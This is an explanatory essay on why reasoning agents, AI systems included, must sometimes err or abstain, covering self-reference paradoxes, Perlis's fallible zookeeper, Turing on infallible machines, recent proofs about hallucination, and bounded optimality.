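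An agent that drops positive introspection can still face a contradiction about its own knowledge. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the Knower paradox, which is based on a sentence G equivalent to "I do not know G". If I know G, then G is true, so I don't know it. Therefore I don't know G. But that is what G states, so I have proved G, and surely I know what I have proved. The contradiction requires only that whatever the agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. Ahrenbach's logics keep both assumptions, so although they block Löb's theorem, an agent that can form G still needs a further restriction. The textbook concludes that anyone who keeps standard logic and the truth of knowledge must deny that one can come to know G by working through its proof.

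Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason had found contradictions of this sort decades earlier, and many researchers responded by treating "knows" and "believes" as modal operators, which attach to whole sentences, rather than predicates, which apply to the names of sentences. Perlis showed that this change does not prevent the contradictions once the modal language can express the same self-reference. But Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, maintains that consistent theories of self-referential belief and knowledge are possible.

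### Whether people can do what machines can't

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's results to argue that the human mind isn't a machine. If they are right, the limits in the previous sections apply to an AI but not to us. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out the basic argument without naming either of them:

1. Let M be the set of all mathematical statements that I accept, together with everything that follows from them.
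2. If my mind is equivalent to a computer program, then some program can list the members of M.
3. Gödel's method then produces a sentence G that is true but not in M.
4. But I can see that G is true, so G is in M after all.
5. This is a contradiction, so my mind is not equivalent to a computer program.

The usual reply is that Gödel's proof establishes only that if M is consistent, then G is true. A machine can prove this conditional too, and doing so is a step in the standard proof of the second incompleteness theorem. To conclude that G is true, I must know that M is consistent. A general feeling that my mathematical beliefs are in order isn't enough, because I also have to know that M is exactly the set of those beliefs.

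I may know neither. Gottlob Frege thought his system for deriving arithmetic from logic was sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Someone who claims to know that all their mathematical beliefs are consistent is in much the same position as Smullyan's visitor. The textbook also notes that step 4 resembles the assumption behind the Knower paradox, which is that I can come to know a sentence by working through its proof. The Knower paradox yields a contradiction without any premise about machines, so the contradiction in step 5 is weak evidence against the premise that the mind is a machine.

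Gödel himself drew a narrower conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Nobody can set out a definite list of axioms and consistently claim both that they see the axioms are all correct and that the axioms contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency is a mathematical truth that doesn't follow from them. Adding it as a new axiom produces a longer list with the same limitation. The argument applies to people as well as programs.

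### An agent that believes it is sometimes wrong

Even if an agent shouldn't believe that it never errs, believing that it sometimes does also leads to trouble, as the philosopher D. C. Makinson pointed out in 1965. A careful historian, for example, might write a book that makes 300 statements, each of which she has checked and believes. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of the 300 is false.

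Her 301 beliefs can't all be true, because if the 300 statements are all true, the preface is false. So by admitting that she is fallible, she has guaranteed that she has at least one false belief. A colleague who believes the same 300 statements but writes no preface might have no false beliefs. Yet she seems more sensible than the colleague.

Her admission is much less harmful than the visitor's conceit. It doesn't lead her to believe anything false about history, and the admission itself is false only if the book has no mistakes, which is unlikely.

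An agent might go further and believe "at least one of my beliefs is false", where "my beliefs" includes this one. Assuming that this belief is either true or false, Smullyan proves that the agent is right. If the belief were false, the agent would have a false belief, and so the belief would be true. The assumption is questionable, because logic surely can't reveal a mistake in an agent whose only other belief is that 2 + 2 = 4. Perlis observes in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* that if all the agent's other beliefs are true, the new one is equivalent to its own denial, like "this sentence is false". The preface doesn't have this problem, because it concerns only the 300 statements that follow it.

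An agent can even be consistent and still believe that it is inconsistent. If we add the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to ordinary arithmetic, the resulting system is consistent, because arithmetic can't refute the new axiom. The system can prove that it is inconsistent, which is false. Smullyan shows that any agent with such a belief must have at least one false belief. If the agent is inconsistent, it believes a contradiction, and if it is consistent, this belief is false.

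### The zookeeper's thousand birds

An agent can believe "some of my beliefs are false" without contradicting itself. The computer scientist David Israel suggested in 1980 that this is a contradiction, because the agent believes each of its beliefs and also that one of them is false. Perlis replied that the agent can't derive a contradiction unless it knows what its beliefs are. To derive one from α, β and "one of my beliefs is false", it would also have to believe that it has no other beliefs, which would itself be another belief. In his later, similar example, an agent counted its own beliefs and got the number wrong.

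In 1986 Perlis found a realistic case in which the agent does have the list it needs. The case involves default reasoning, in which an agent draws a conclusion because it knows of nothing against it. For example, an agent told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, but takes the conclusion back if it later learns that Tweety is an ostrich. Such an agent should know that some of its conclusions will be wrong. It should also remember what it has concluded, or it will have trouble correcting its mistakes.

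Perlis calls an agent Socratic if it believes that at least one of the default conclusions it still holds is false. He calls it recollective if it can list every default conclusion it has drawn and knows which ones it still holds. He proved that no consistent agent with full powers of logical deduction can be both.

His example is a zookeeper with a written record of 1,000 birds. None of them is known to be ill or flightless, so the zookeeper has concluded of each that it can fly. The contradiction arises in four steps:

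1. The zookeeper believes "bird 1 can fly", "bird 2 can fly" and so on up to bird 1,000.
2. The zookeeper remembers that these are all the default conclusions on record and that none has been withdrawn.
3. The zookeeper also believes that at least one default conclusion on record is false.
4. It follows that bird 1 can't fly, or bird 2 can't fly, or so on up to bird 1,000, which contradicts step 1.

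Suppose the zookeeper discovers that bird 17 has a broken wing and withdraws the conclusion that it can fly. The contradiction disappears if the zookeeper now thinks the other 999 conclusions are all right, but it returns if the zookeeper still expects a mistake among so many. Perlis expected a sensible agent to move in and out of contradiction like this as it found and corrected its errors.

He also tried adding admissions of fallibility to the three leading formal theories of default reasoning of the time, and each had a different problem. In the non-monotonic logic of Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, stating that the rule "birds fly unless there is reason to think otherwise" has an exception produces an immediate contradiction. Raymond Reiter's default logic avoids the contradiction, but if the zookeeper uses it to consider the birds one at a time, he concludes that the first 999 can fly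 and then has to conclude that the last one can't, only because it came last. In John McCarthy's circumscription, merely adding "some bird can't fly" stops the agent from concluding that Tweety can, because Tweety might be that bird.

### Three ways out

The zookeeper could avoid the contradiction by having degrees of belief. Suppose the zookeeper is 99% confident of each bird that it can fly and treats the birds as independent. The probability that all 1,000 can fly is then 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. So the zookeeper can be nearly certain of each bird that it can fly, and even more certain that at least one can't. The expected number of birds that can't fly is ten.

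These figures also explain behaviour that Perlis found puzzling. His zookeeper won't leave any cage door open and sees no reason to send any particular bird to the vet, but worries when the vet doesn't turn up for work. This is consistent, because any given bird has a 99% chance of flying away if its door is left open, while the zoo probably has ten birds that can't fly and so needs a vet.

Perlis objects that agents often have to treat a probable statement as true. Someone who walks to where they parked their car, without checking the bus timetable in case the car is gone, is relying on the car being there. Perlis counts a statement used this way in planning as a belief, whatever probability the agent would give it if asked. An agent could avoid contradictory beliefs of this kind by hedging every plan against every possible mistake, but that would take a great deal of planning.

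Degrees of belief don't remove every problem with self-reference either. Let q be the statement "this agent gives q a probability below one half", and suppose that the agent always knows exactly what probabilities it assigns. If it gives q a probability below one half, it knows that q is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives q a probability of one half or more, it knows that q is false and should give it 0. Any probability it gives q is therefore inconsistent with what it knows. The agent can avoid this inconsistency if it is slightly unsure of its own probabilities.

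The author could also be more cautious and write "there may be mistakes in this book" instead of "there are mistakes in this book". This is compatible with all 300 statements and doesn't guarantee that she has a false belief, but it is less informative. If long experience shows that books like hers contain about five mistakes each, "there may be mistakes" leaves out much of what she knows.

An ideal reasoner of the kind that Löb's theorem covers can contradict itself by admitting its limits in the wrong way. Suppose it believes "I will never be able to establish that I'm consistent". It then accepts "if I believe that I'm consistent, then I am" as trivially true, because it thinks the condition will never be met. By Löb's theorem it comes to believe that it is consistent, and soon contradicts itself. The same happens if it believes any statement of the form "I will never believe A". It can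 safely believe "if I'm consistent, I will never prove it". It can also report that it has found no such proof so far, which it can check in its records.

The remaining option is to live with the contradiction. In Perlis's account, the zookeeper may believe 1,000 separate statements and refuse to combine them into "all the birds can fly". Many people do this without noticing, and it is reasonable, because statements that are each probable may be improbable together. But the agent then has to give up the ordinary rule that anyone who accepts X and Y separately may accept "X and Y", and it needs some way to tell when a chain of reasoning relies on too many uncertain premises.

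In *Consistency at the Core of Commonsense* (2011), Perlis proposes that an agent treat a contradiction as a sign that something needs repair. If the agent expected B and observed the opposite, it should stop deducing things from both, examine its own beliefs, and use a small set of general strategies, such as trying again, asking for help, practising the task or giving up. Researchers have built such repair procedures into working systems, including a design called the metacognitive loop.

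This approach works best when the contradiction points to the mistake. An agent that expected a door to be open and finds it shut knows which belief to revise. The zookeeper knows only that one of 1,000 entries is wrong, so it may be best to mark them all as tentative.

Perlis leaves open whether the agent should store its repair strategies in a separate module or among its ordinary beliefs. In a separate module, they can't be corrupted by a contradiction among the agent's other beliefs, but the agent has difficulty explaining or improving them and can't easily notice when they go wrong. If they are among its ordinary beliefs, the agent can reason about them, but a contradiction elsewhere may spread to them.

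### Doubting one's own rationality

So far the agent has doubted its beliefs while trusting its ability to reason. Philosophers disagree about whether a perfectly rational agent could have reason to doubt that ability. David Christensen argues that it could. Suppose a flawless logician proves a theorem and then learns from a reliable source that someone has probably slipped her a drug that makes people reason badly without noticing. The drug has had no effect, but she cannot know this. Staying completely certain of the theorem would be reckless, so she should become less confident.

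But probability theory requires complete certainty in every logical truth, and the theorem is one. The logician must therefore either violate the rules of probability by lowering her confidence or ignore good evidence about herself. Christensen concludes that the ideals of rationality can conflict, so even a perfect reasoner may be unable to satisfy them all.

Some philosophers, including Michael Titelbaum, disagree. He argues that someone who has reasoned correctly may rationally stand by the conclusion, even when misleading evidence suggests that the reasoning was bad. But if the drug really had affected the logician, she would feel just as entitled to stand by her conclusion, so advice to trust correct reasoning is of little use to an agent that can't tell whether its reasoning is correct.

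Sherrilyn Roush argues that an agent can often doubt itself without breaking the rules of probability. It can treat its own confidence like the reading of an instrument whose accuracy is known. If a witness is 90% confident that she recognises a suspect, but learns that witnesses like her are right only 70% of the time when they feel that sure, she should lower her confidence to 70%. More generally, if an agent has confidence x in a statement, and learns that such statements are true with probability y when it has confidence x in them, it should change its confidence to y.

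This method suits an AI that keeps a record of its predictions, but it doesn't resolve Christensen's case. A logical truth has probability 1 however unreliable the person who believes it, so Roush's rule gives the logician no reason to lower her confidence in the theorem. She doubts whether the theorem is a logical truth at all, and a theory that requires certainty about all logical truths can't represent that doubt. In practice she, or an AI in her place, could run the proof through a separately written proof checker. The result wouldn't depend on the reasoning she doubts, although she would still have to trust herself to read it correctly.

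## Whether an AI that always answers must sometimes be wrong

Suppose someone asks a machine, "Will you answer no to this question?", and the machine can print only "yes" or "no". "Yes" is wrong because the machine didn't answer no, and "no" is wrong because it did. The machine would still be wrong if it chose its answer at random.

A machine that can also stay silent avoids the error. If it stays silent, the true answer to the question is "no", because the machine never answered no. A bystander or a second machine can give this answer, and so can the first machine a minute later, if someone asks "Did you answer no?" It just can't give it in reply to the original question. Printing "I don't know" also declines to answer, but unlike silence it can be literally false, because a machine that has worked out that it will print those words does know that it won't answer no.

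The machine gets the question wrong because the fact it is asked about depends on its reply. A class faces the same problem if its teacher promises to set a test on Friday if and only if the class predicts that she won't. Changing how well the machine knows itself would not help, and even a toy that prints "yes" to everything gets the question wrong.

### Turing on infallible machines

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, Turing considered an argument that machines can't be intelligent. For some logical systems, no machine can sort every formula into provable or unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the argument, a mathematician who got stuck would look for new methods of proof, and so ought eventually to settle any formula.

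Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, whose designers could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, but we tend not to count those blunders and give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems come close to proving this, but that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility.

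Turing put this more exactly in a 1948 report, where he said that if we won't tolerate an occasional wrong result, any given machine will in some cases be unable to give an answer at all. In a 1951 radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he suggested that mathematicians' mistakes are an unavoidable consequence of their power to hit on entirely new methods.

The 1948 statement follows from the theorems, but the 1947 one needs a further assumption, either that an intelligent machine would not stay silent or that it can't look for new methods without announcing some false results. The second assumption is doubtful, at least in mathematics. An AI can guess freely at proofs and publish only those that pass a proof checker. It makes many mistakes along the way, but if the checker is sound, none of its published theorems is false. However, it publishes nothing when it finds no proof.

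### One problem in many wordings

More recently, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, argued that an AI that reasons consistently and always answers must hallucinate, that is, give wrong but plausible answers. Consistent reasoning means giving the same answer when a question is reworded. For example, anyone who can tell that Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm, should give the same answer when the question mentions John first. Their Consistent Reasoning Paradox has five parts, which they illustrate with a problem about doses.

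Suppose a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, A and B, which may deliver it at different rates. The AI must choose how many seconds of each to give to minimize the total time. If A delivers 1/10 per second and B delivers 1/2, the answer is two seconds of B and none of A. In general, the patient should get only the faster treatment. If both deliver 1/2 per second, any way of dividing the two seconds between them is correct.

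The wordings differ because they describe the rates in different ways. In 1936 Turing defined a computable number as one that a program can calculate to any precision. A program describes a number in this sense if, given any whole number n, it outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of that number. For example, one program for 1/2 always outputs 1/2, and another outputs 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ. Both describe the same number, so replacing one with the other in a question gives an equivalent question.

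The first part of the paradox is that an AI can be right about every problem in a suitable collection if it receives only one wording of each. The collection contains only one problem with a tie, so the AI can store the chosen wording of that problem and its correct answer. For any other wording, it can run both programs with increasing precision until it can tell which rate is higher. Given a different wording of the tie, it computes forever. It never gives a wrong answer, but it doesn't reason consistently, because it can solve the tie in one wording and not in another.

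### A rate that waits for the answer

The second part is that an AI that answers every wording will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. The proof uses programs that imitate a tie until the AI has committed itself:

1. The programs for the two rates contain a copy of the AI and can reconstruct the question that the AI has been asked, which includes their own text.
2. When someone runs them with precision n, they simulate the AI on this question for n steps. If the AI has not answered by then, both programs output 1/2.
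3. Suppose the AI answers "two seconds of B" at step t. From precision t onwards, the programs make A's rate higher than B's by 2⁻ᵗ.
4. If the AI gives any other answer, they make B's rate higher by the same amount.

In step 3 the right answer is to use only A, and in step 4 it is to use only B, so the AI is wrong in both cases. Dividing the time equally also fails, because that leads to step 4. The earlier outputs of 1/2 are still valid, because at any precision n below t they only had to be within 2⁻ⁿ of the true rate, and they were. Even if the AI reads the programs and understands exactly what they do, this doesn't help it, just as self-knowledge doesn't help a machine that must answer yes or no about its own answer.

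The AI could compare the rates if they were given as ordinary fractions, but they are given as programs, and no finite number of outputs can prove that two rates are equal. After 20 outputs of 1/2 from each program, the AI knows both rates to within about a millionth, but one could still be slightly higher.

The proof counts an answer as correct if it is within 0.1 of a correct one, but an answer can be much further off and still be almost as good. Suppose the AI prescribes two seconds of B and A then turns out to be faster by 2⁻²⁰ per second. The prescription is wrong by two seconds for each treatment, yet the patient gets the full dose and the treatment takes only about four millionths of a second longer than necessary. If the AI only had to come within a thousandth of the right dose and the shortest time, it could always succeed by reading the rates precisely enough and choosing whichever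 treatment looked faster. So the paradox depends on requiring the AI to identify the best treatment even when the difference hardly matters.

It also depends on very long questions. Bastounis and colleagues show how to use an AI's code to write any number of questions that it will fail. In the programming language MATLAB, a trillion of these questions would each be at most 3,312 characters longer than the AI's program. They point out that a question needs to include only the code that handles basic arithmetic, which may be a small part of the program. But a large language model has no obvious separate part for arithmetic, so a question might have to include all the model's weights, which would make it far too long for the model to read.

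In reply to the objection about length, they argue that an AI with human-level intelligence can't limit how long a question it accepts. A person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 00…01 however many zeros it had, they say, so an AI that refused long questions would fail to match a human. But finding that digit only requires scrolling to the end, so the example doesn't show that a person could answer a question that required understanding a program of the same length.

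### Checking, explaining and giving up

According to the third part of the paradox, using a second AI to check the first one's answers is harder than solving the original problems. Any checker that always gives a verdict will itself be wrong infinitely often, even if it is given a correct solution to each problem. Suppose the AI has answered "two seconds of B" and the checker is told that "two seconds of A" is correct. The AI is also right if there is a tie, but wrong if A is very slightly faster, so the checker still has to determine whether there is a tie.

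Adding randomness doesn't help either. If a randomised checker had a better than even chance of being right on every question, one could turn it into a checker that is always right by trying all sequences of coin tosses of increasing length, until sequences with more than half of the total probability give the same verdict. Since no checker is always right, no randomised checker beats a coin toss on every question. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a human-level AI "cannot be 'almost sure'". This is misleading if it suggests that checking is useless, because a checker could be right about 999 of every 1,000 questions people actually ask and still do no better than a coin toss on a few contrived ones.

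The fourth part is that an AI may give a correct answer that neither it nor any other AI can justify, meaning prove from the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC). For example, two programs could output 1/2 while they search for a contradiction in ZFC, and make A slightly faster if they find one. If ZFC is consistent, they never find one, the rates are equal, and "two seconds of B" is correct. But a proof of this from ZFC would also prove that ZFC is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. An AI could still have the right answer stored in its memory, even though no such proof exists.

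If an AI may answer "I don't know", it can handle every wording, never be wrong, and justify each answer it gives. Given a question and a time limit, it runs the two programs with increasing precision. Once it has computed each rate to within 2⁻¹⁰, if the results differ by more than 2⁻⁹, it knows which treatment is faster and can explain why. If time runs out first, it says "I don't know". With enough time, it will solve every problem except those where the two rates are equal.

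The AI needs the time limit because, when it has found no difference so far, it can't tell whether more time would reveal one or whether it is looking at a tie. Bastounis and colleagues describe this with an "I don't know" function, which has the value 1 for questions the AI will eventually answer and 0 for the rest. A program can confirm a value of 1 by waiting for the answer. But if the AI eventually answers everything except the tie, no program can compute the function for all wordings of these problems. The AI therefore has to try and give up, as people do, instead of deciding in advance which questions are too hard.

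The paper proves that the AI must either err or abstain. It summarizes this as human-like intelligence coming with "human-like fallibility", but it counts a person's inability to answer every question as a form of fallibility, and an agent that says "I don't know" has not reached a false conclusion.

### Other arguments that hallucination is unavoidable

A chatbot that answers every question about whether a program will stop must sometimes be wrong, because of the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues call this a trivial consequence of known theorems. They consider their own result different because some AI can solve every problem in their collection, and errors become unavoidable only when the AI must also accept other wordings of the same problems. The problems in the collection are also strictly easier than the halting problem.

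Ziwei Xu and colleagues (2024) use another diagonal argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They list all the language models of some computable kind and define the "correct" answer to each question so that every model on the list gets something wrong. The first model's answer to the first question is incorrect by definition, as is the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. They count any departure from the correct answer as hallucination, including "I don't know". If we don't count that reply as an error, the argument no longer shows that any model has to make one.

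### Accurate, trusted and at human level

A theorem from 2025 allows abstention from the start. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once, which they define as follows:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, but if it has any chance at all of giving a particular answer, that answer must be correct.
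- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. Their reasons may be proofs, tests or both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The simplest version of the proof uses a system that always gives some reply and a program G, built like D in the halting problem. G runs forever if the system answers that G will stop, and stops at once if the system gives any other reply. If the system is accurate, it can't answer that G will stop, so G does stop. People who trust the system can work this out in a few lines, and so solve a problem the system can't.

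The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may never finish. In that version, G checks each step of a purported complete record of the system's reasoning about some program, instead of running the system. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that the program always stops, G runs that program on the same input and returns a different output. Otherwise G stops. If a genuine record ended with the verdict that G itself always stops, then G, given that record, would have to return an output different from its own.

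Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from the argument of Lucas and Penrose that the human mind isn't a machine. They claim only that people who trust an accurate AI can solve a problem it can't, not that humans can outdo every AI. Without that trust, people can prove only "if the system is accurate, G will stop", which the system may well be able to prove too. But like Smullyan's conceited visitor, the system would make a mistake if it relied on its own accuracy to conclude that G will stop.

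It is therefore questionable whether the theorem concerns human ability at all, since the advantage belongs to anyone whose answer the program doesn't contradict. A second AI that trusted the first could solve the same problem. And if a program asked a particular mathematician whether it would stop, and then did the opposite, she would have to keep quiet, while colleagues who trusted her could give the answer. It is also odd to call the human solution "provably correct" when it relies on trust, which may be only an assumption based on good test results.

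The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, because a single unsolved problem violates it. Panigrahy and Sharan defend this by analogy with chess, arguing that we would doubt a system was at human level if it struggled with positions that most players could easily solve. This is reasonable for ordinary chess positions. It is less convincing for a problem built around the system's own code, since a person would find an equivalent problem just as awkward.

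They also prove versions that don't involve programs running forever. Suppose a program asks the system whether it will still be running after a million steps, and stops at once if the system says it will. Otherwise it keeps going. An accurate system can't give the correct answer, "still running", until the million steps are almost over, because the program would have time to stop after an earlier answer and make it wrong. People who trust the system know immediately that the program won't stop in time. So a system that has to reply quickly can still have to abstain on a question it could settle by simulating a finite number of steps.

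Whether a program finishes can be treated as a question about a map. Each state of the program is a point, each step is an arrow, and the program finishes if the arrows lead from the start to a finishing point. Planning problems work in a similar way, as do questions about other behaviour, such as whether a program ever enters a state that its designers have listed as harmful.

The problem remains if the system gives probabilities instead of definite answers. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that only has to be calibrated, in the loose sense that when it says a program halts with probability p, the true probability is within 0.25 of p. Every such system that always finishes running must abstain every time on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%.

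### Why training and grading reward guessing

None of these proofs explains why a language model gives a made-up birthday for a stranger. The question isn't built around the model's code, and the model could answer "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) offers a statistical explanation based on how developers train and test models.

A model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow patterns, such as the spelling of plurals, and the model can work out cases it hasn't seen. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so a model can know one only if it appeared in the training text. The proportion of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the proportion missing from the text, a principle from Turing's wartime work with the statistician I. J. Good. Kalai and colleagues use it to derive a lower limit on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in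 the training text appear only once, a model that has learned to imitate the text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This limit applies to models that answer in the style of the text they have read, which seldom contains the words "I don't know". Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and no chance if it abstains. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining on such a test, so developers who choose models by their scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

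"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero, a model gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With a 90% chance, it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

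OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini was slightly better by the usual measure, the share of correct answers, which does not reflect that it made nearly three times as many errors.

Unlike the diagonal arguments, this one predicts mistakes on ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that they are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

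### What it costs to say nothing

The diagonal proofs all allow an AI to abstain, so an argument that an intelligent AI must err needs the premise that it must always answer. Bastounis and colleagues come closest to defending this premise when they argue that a human-level AI should pass Turing's test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person, and should therefore reason consistently. But a person asked their trick question about doses would probably give up, so an AI that always answered would be easier to tell from a human.

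Sometimes an agent has to choose. If a doctor refuses to pick a treatment because the rates may be equal, the patient gets neither. But an agent can choose without claiming to know which option is better. An AI can give two seconds of B and record that it couldn't tell which treatment was faster. The action may turn out slightly worse than the alternative, but the AI hasn't concluded anything false. Similarly, an AI that gives a 70% chance of rain hasn't made a false statement if the day stays dry, although a long series of such forecasts may show that its probabilities are unreliable.

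The contrived cases could also arise in practice. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that questions about programs that call the AI itself may become less far-fetched as general-purpose systems spread. A coding agent might well have to judge a script that uses the same agent as a component. Such a script would rarely be designed to do the opposite of what the agent predicts, but people sometimes have reasons to write programs that defeat a prediction. Someone who writes malicious software can run it past a virus scanner repeatedly, changing it until the scanner approves it. The resulting program exploits that scanner's particular mistakes.

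As with the halting problem, patching the AI after such a case fixes only that case. But if the AI abstains on one contrived program and handles millions of ordinary ones, it remains just as useful, even though it doesn't meet the definition of human-level reasoning.

Abstaining limits an AI that has to learn about the world much more than it limits a theorem prover, which can report only what it has proved and still have plenty to report. An AI that has seen ten thousand white swans can't prove that the next will be white. If it refused to say anything that might be false, it could hardly tell anyone what the next swan will look like, whether a medicine will work or whether a bridge will hold. It can make fewer errors by demanding more confidence before it answers, but it will then withhold many correct answers too. In the comparison of OpenAI's models, the more cautious one had a rate of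 correct answers only two percentage points lower, but the loss may be larger for other models and subjects. The tradeoff also depends on how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, since an AI that is sure of its mistakes will abstain on the wrong questions.

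## Errors that come from limited time, memory and data

Chess is finite, so a program could in principle avoid every bad move by following each line of play to its end and choosing the move with the best result it can force. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the example of a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Real programs look some way ahead, estimate who is winning, and sometimes lose because the estimate is wrong. Such errors can occur without a trick question about the program's own code. The program can't avoid them by abstaining, because a player who never moves loses on time.

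### From satisficing to bounded optimality

Economists and philosophers traditionally call an agent perfectly rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. Working out which action has the highest expected utility takes time, so no agent can be perfectly rational except in trivial environments.

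The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying bounded rationality. He concentrated on *satisficing*, in which an agent sets a standard in advance and takes the first option that meets it. A woman selling her house might decide to accept the first offer above £300,000. She may miss a better offer the following week, but she doesn't have to wait for every possible buyer. Russell and Subramanian say Simon's work describes many real agents but gives designers little general guidance. A designer can sometimes calculate the best standard for an agent whose design is otherwise fixed.

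In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished perfect ("type I") rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II rational chess player stops thinking when the likely gain from more thought is not worth the time and effort. The player may therefore choose a losing move without having reasoned badly.

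Russell and Subramanian moved the question from single decisions to whole programs. They call an agent bounded-optimal if, among the set L of programs that its machine M can run, its program p has the highest value V(p, M, E) when run in environment E. They take L to be finite, so a best program always exists, even if none is perfectly rational. In their mail-sorting example, a program that reads addresses slowly but accurately is better than a hasty one only if it finishes before the next letters pile up.

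The best program may be hard to find, so they also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on large enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

Limited memory can change which strategies work well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players betray each other in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the second to last, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that nearly full cooperation can be stable between players with sufficiently limited memory. In the simplest case, the players can't plan to betray each other in the last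 round because they can't count that far.

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people and call it *resource rationality*. A mental strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy the brain could carry out offers a better balance between results and the time and effort of thinking. They use this idea to explain some well-known biases. For example, people often estimate an unfamiliar number by adjusting a familiar one, and they tend to stop adjusting too soon. If each adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before, stopping early can be the best policy, even though it leaves estimates consistently too close to the starting number.

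### How often the best agent is wrong

Suppose an agent answers questions with 90% accuracy after one step of thought and 99% after ten. It scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses c for each step. Its average score is 0.90 − c with one step and 0.99 − 10c with ten. The nine extra steps add 0.09 and subtract 9c, so ten steps are better only if c is below 0.01.

If c is 0.005, the agent should take ten steps, for an average score of 0.94, compared with 0.895 for one step. If c is 0.02, it should take one step, for an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for ten. It will then be wrong one time in ten, and making it always think longer to improve its accuracy will lower its score.

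The result depends heavily on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points and the agent may abstain for a score of 0. Answering after one step now scores 0.9 − 1 − c on average, which is always negative, so the agent should never answer quickly. Answering after ten steps scores 0.99 − 0.1 − 10c, which is positive as long as c is below 0.089. If c is higher than that, the agent should abstain. So the agent errs one time in ten because a quick guess takes little time and a wrong answer does little harm, not because limited time dictates that error rate.

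### Thinking about how long to think

An agent could do better by thinking longer only about the questions that need it. Suppose it answers after one step, uses a second step to check the answer, and takes nine more steps only if the answer is wrong. Suppose the check is perfect and the nine extra steps correct nine out of ten wrong answers. The agent is again right 99% of the time, but it uses only 2.9 steps on average. With c at 0.02, it scores 0.932, which is better than either fixed policy.

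This is metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. Whether the check is worth a step depends on how reliable it is and how many answers are likely to be wrong. Estimating those things also takes time, and so does deciding whether to estimate them. If the agent had to justify every piece of thinking with an earlier calculation, it would never start. Russell and Subramanian add that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. Good's ideal chess player would examine exactly the lines of play that would lead it to the best move in the time available, but it would need a great deal of chess analysis to know which lines those are.

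Designers stop the regress by fixing part of the process in advance. A chess program may have a simple rule for how far to look ahead. Other programs use an *anytime algorithm*, which produces an answer almost immediately and improves it until time runs out, so the only remaining decision is when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald did part of the metareasoning beforehand so that their system could quickly estimate whether another calculation would change its choice.

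Under bounded optimality, the designer compares whole programs over all the situations they may meet, rather than judging each decision separately. This justifies such shortcuts when a program with a fixed rule performs best overall, even though the rule will sometimes stop too early. The designer does this work before the agent starts, so it doesn't use the agent's limited resources, but an agent that redesigns itself has to use its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered how a philosophy department chooses its PhD students, and concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

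### Too few observations

Even with unlimited time, a perfectly rational agent can err, because it chooses according to its own beliefs and the evidence it happens to have seen may be misleading.

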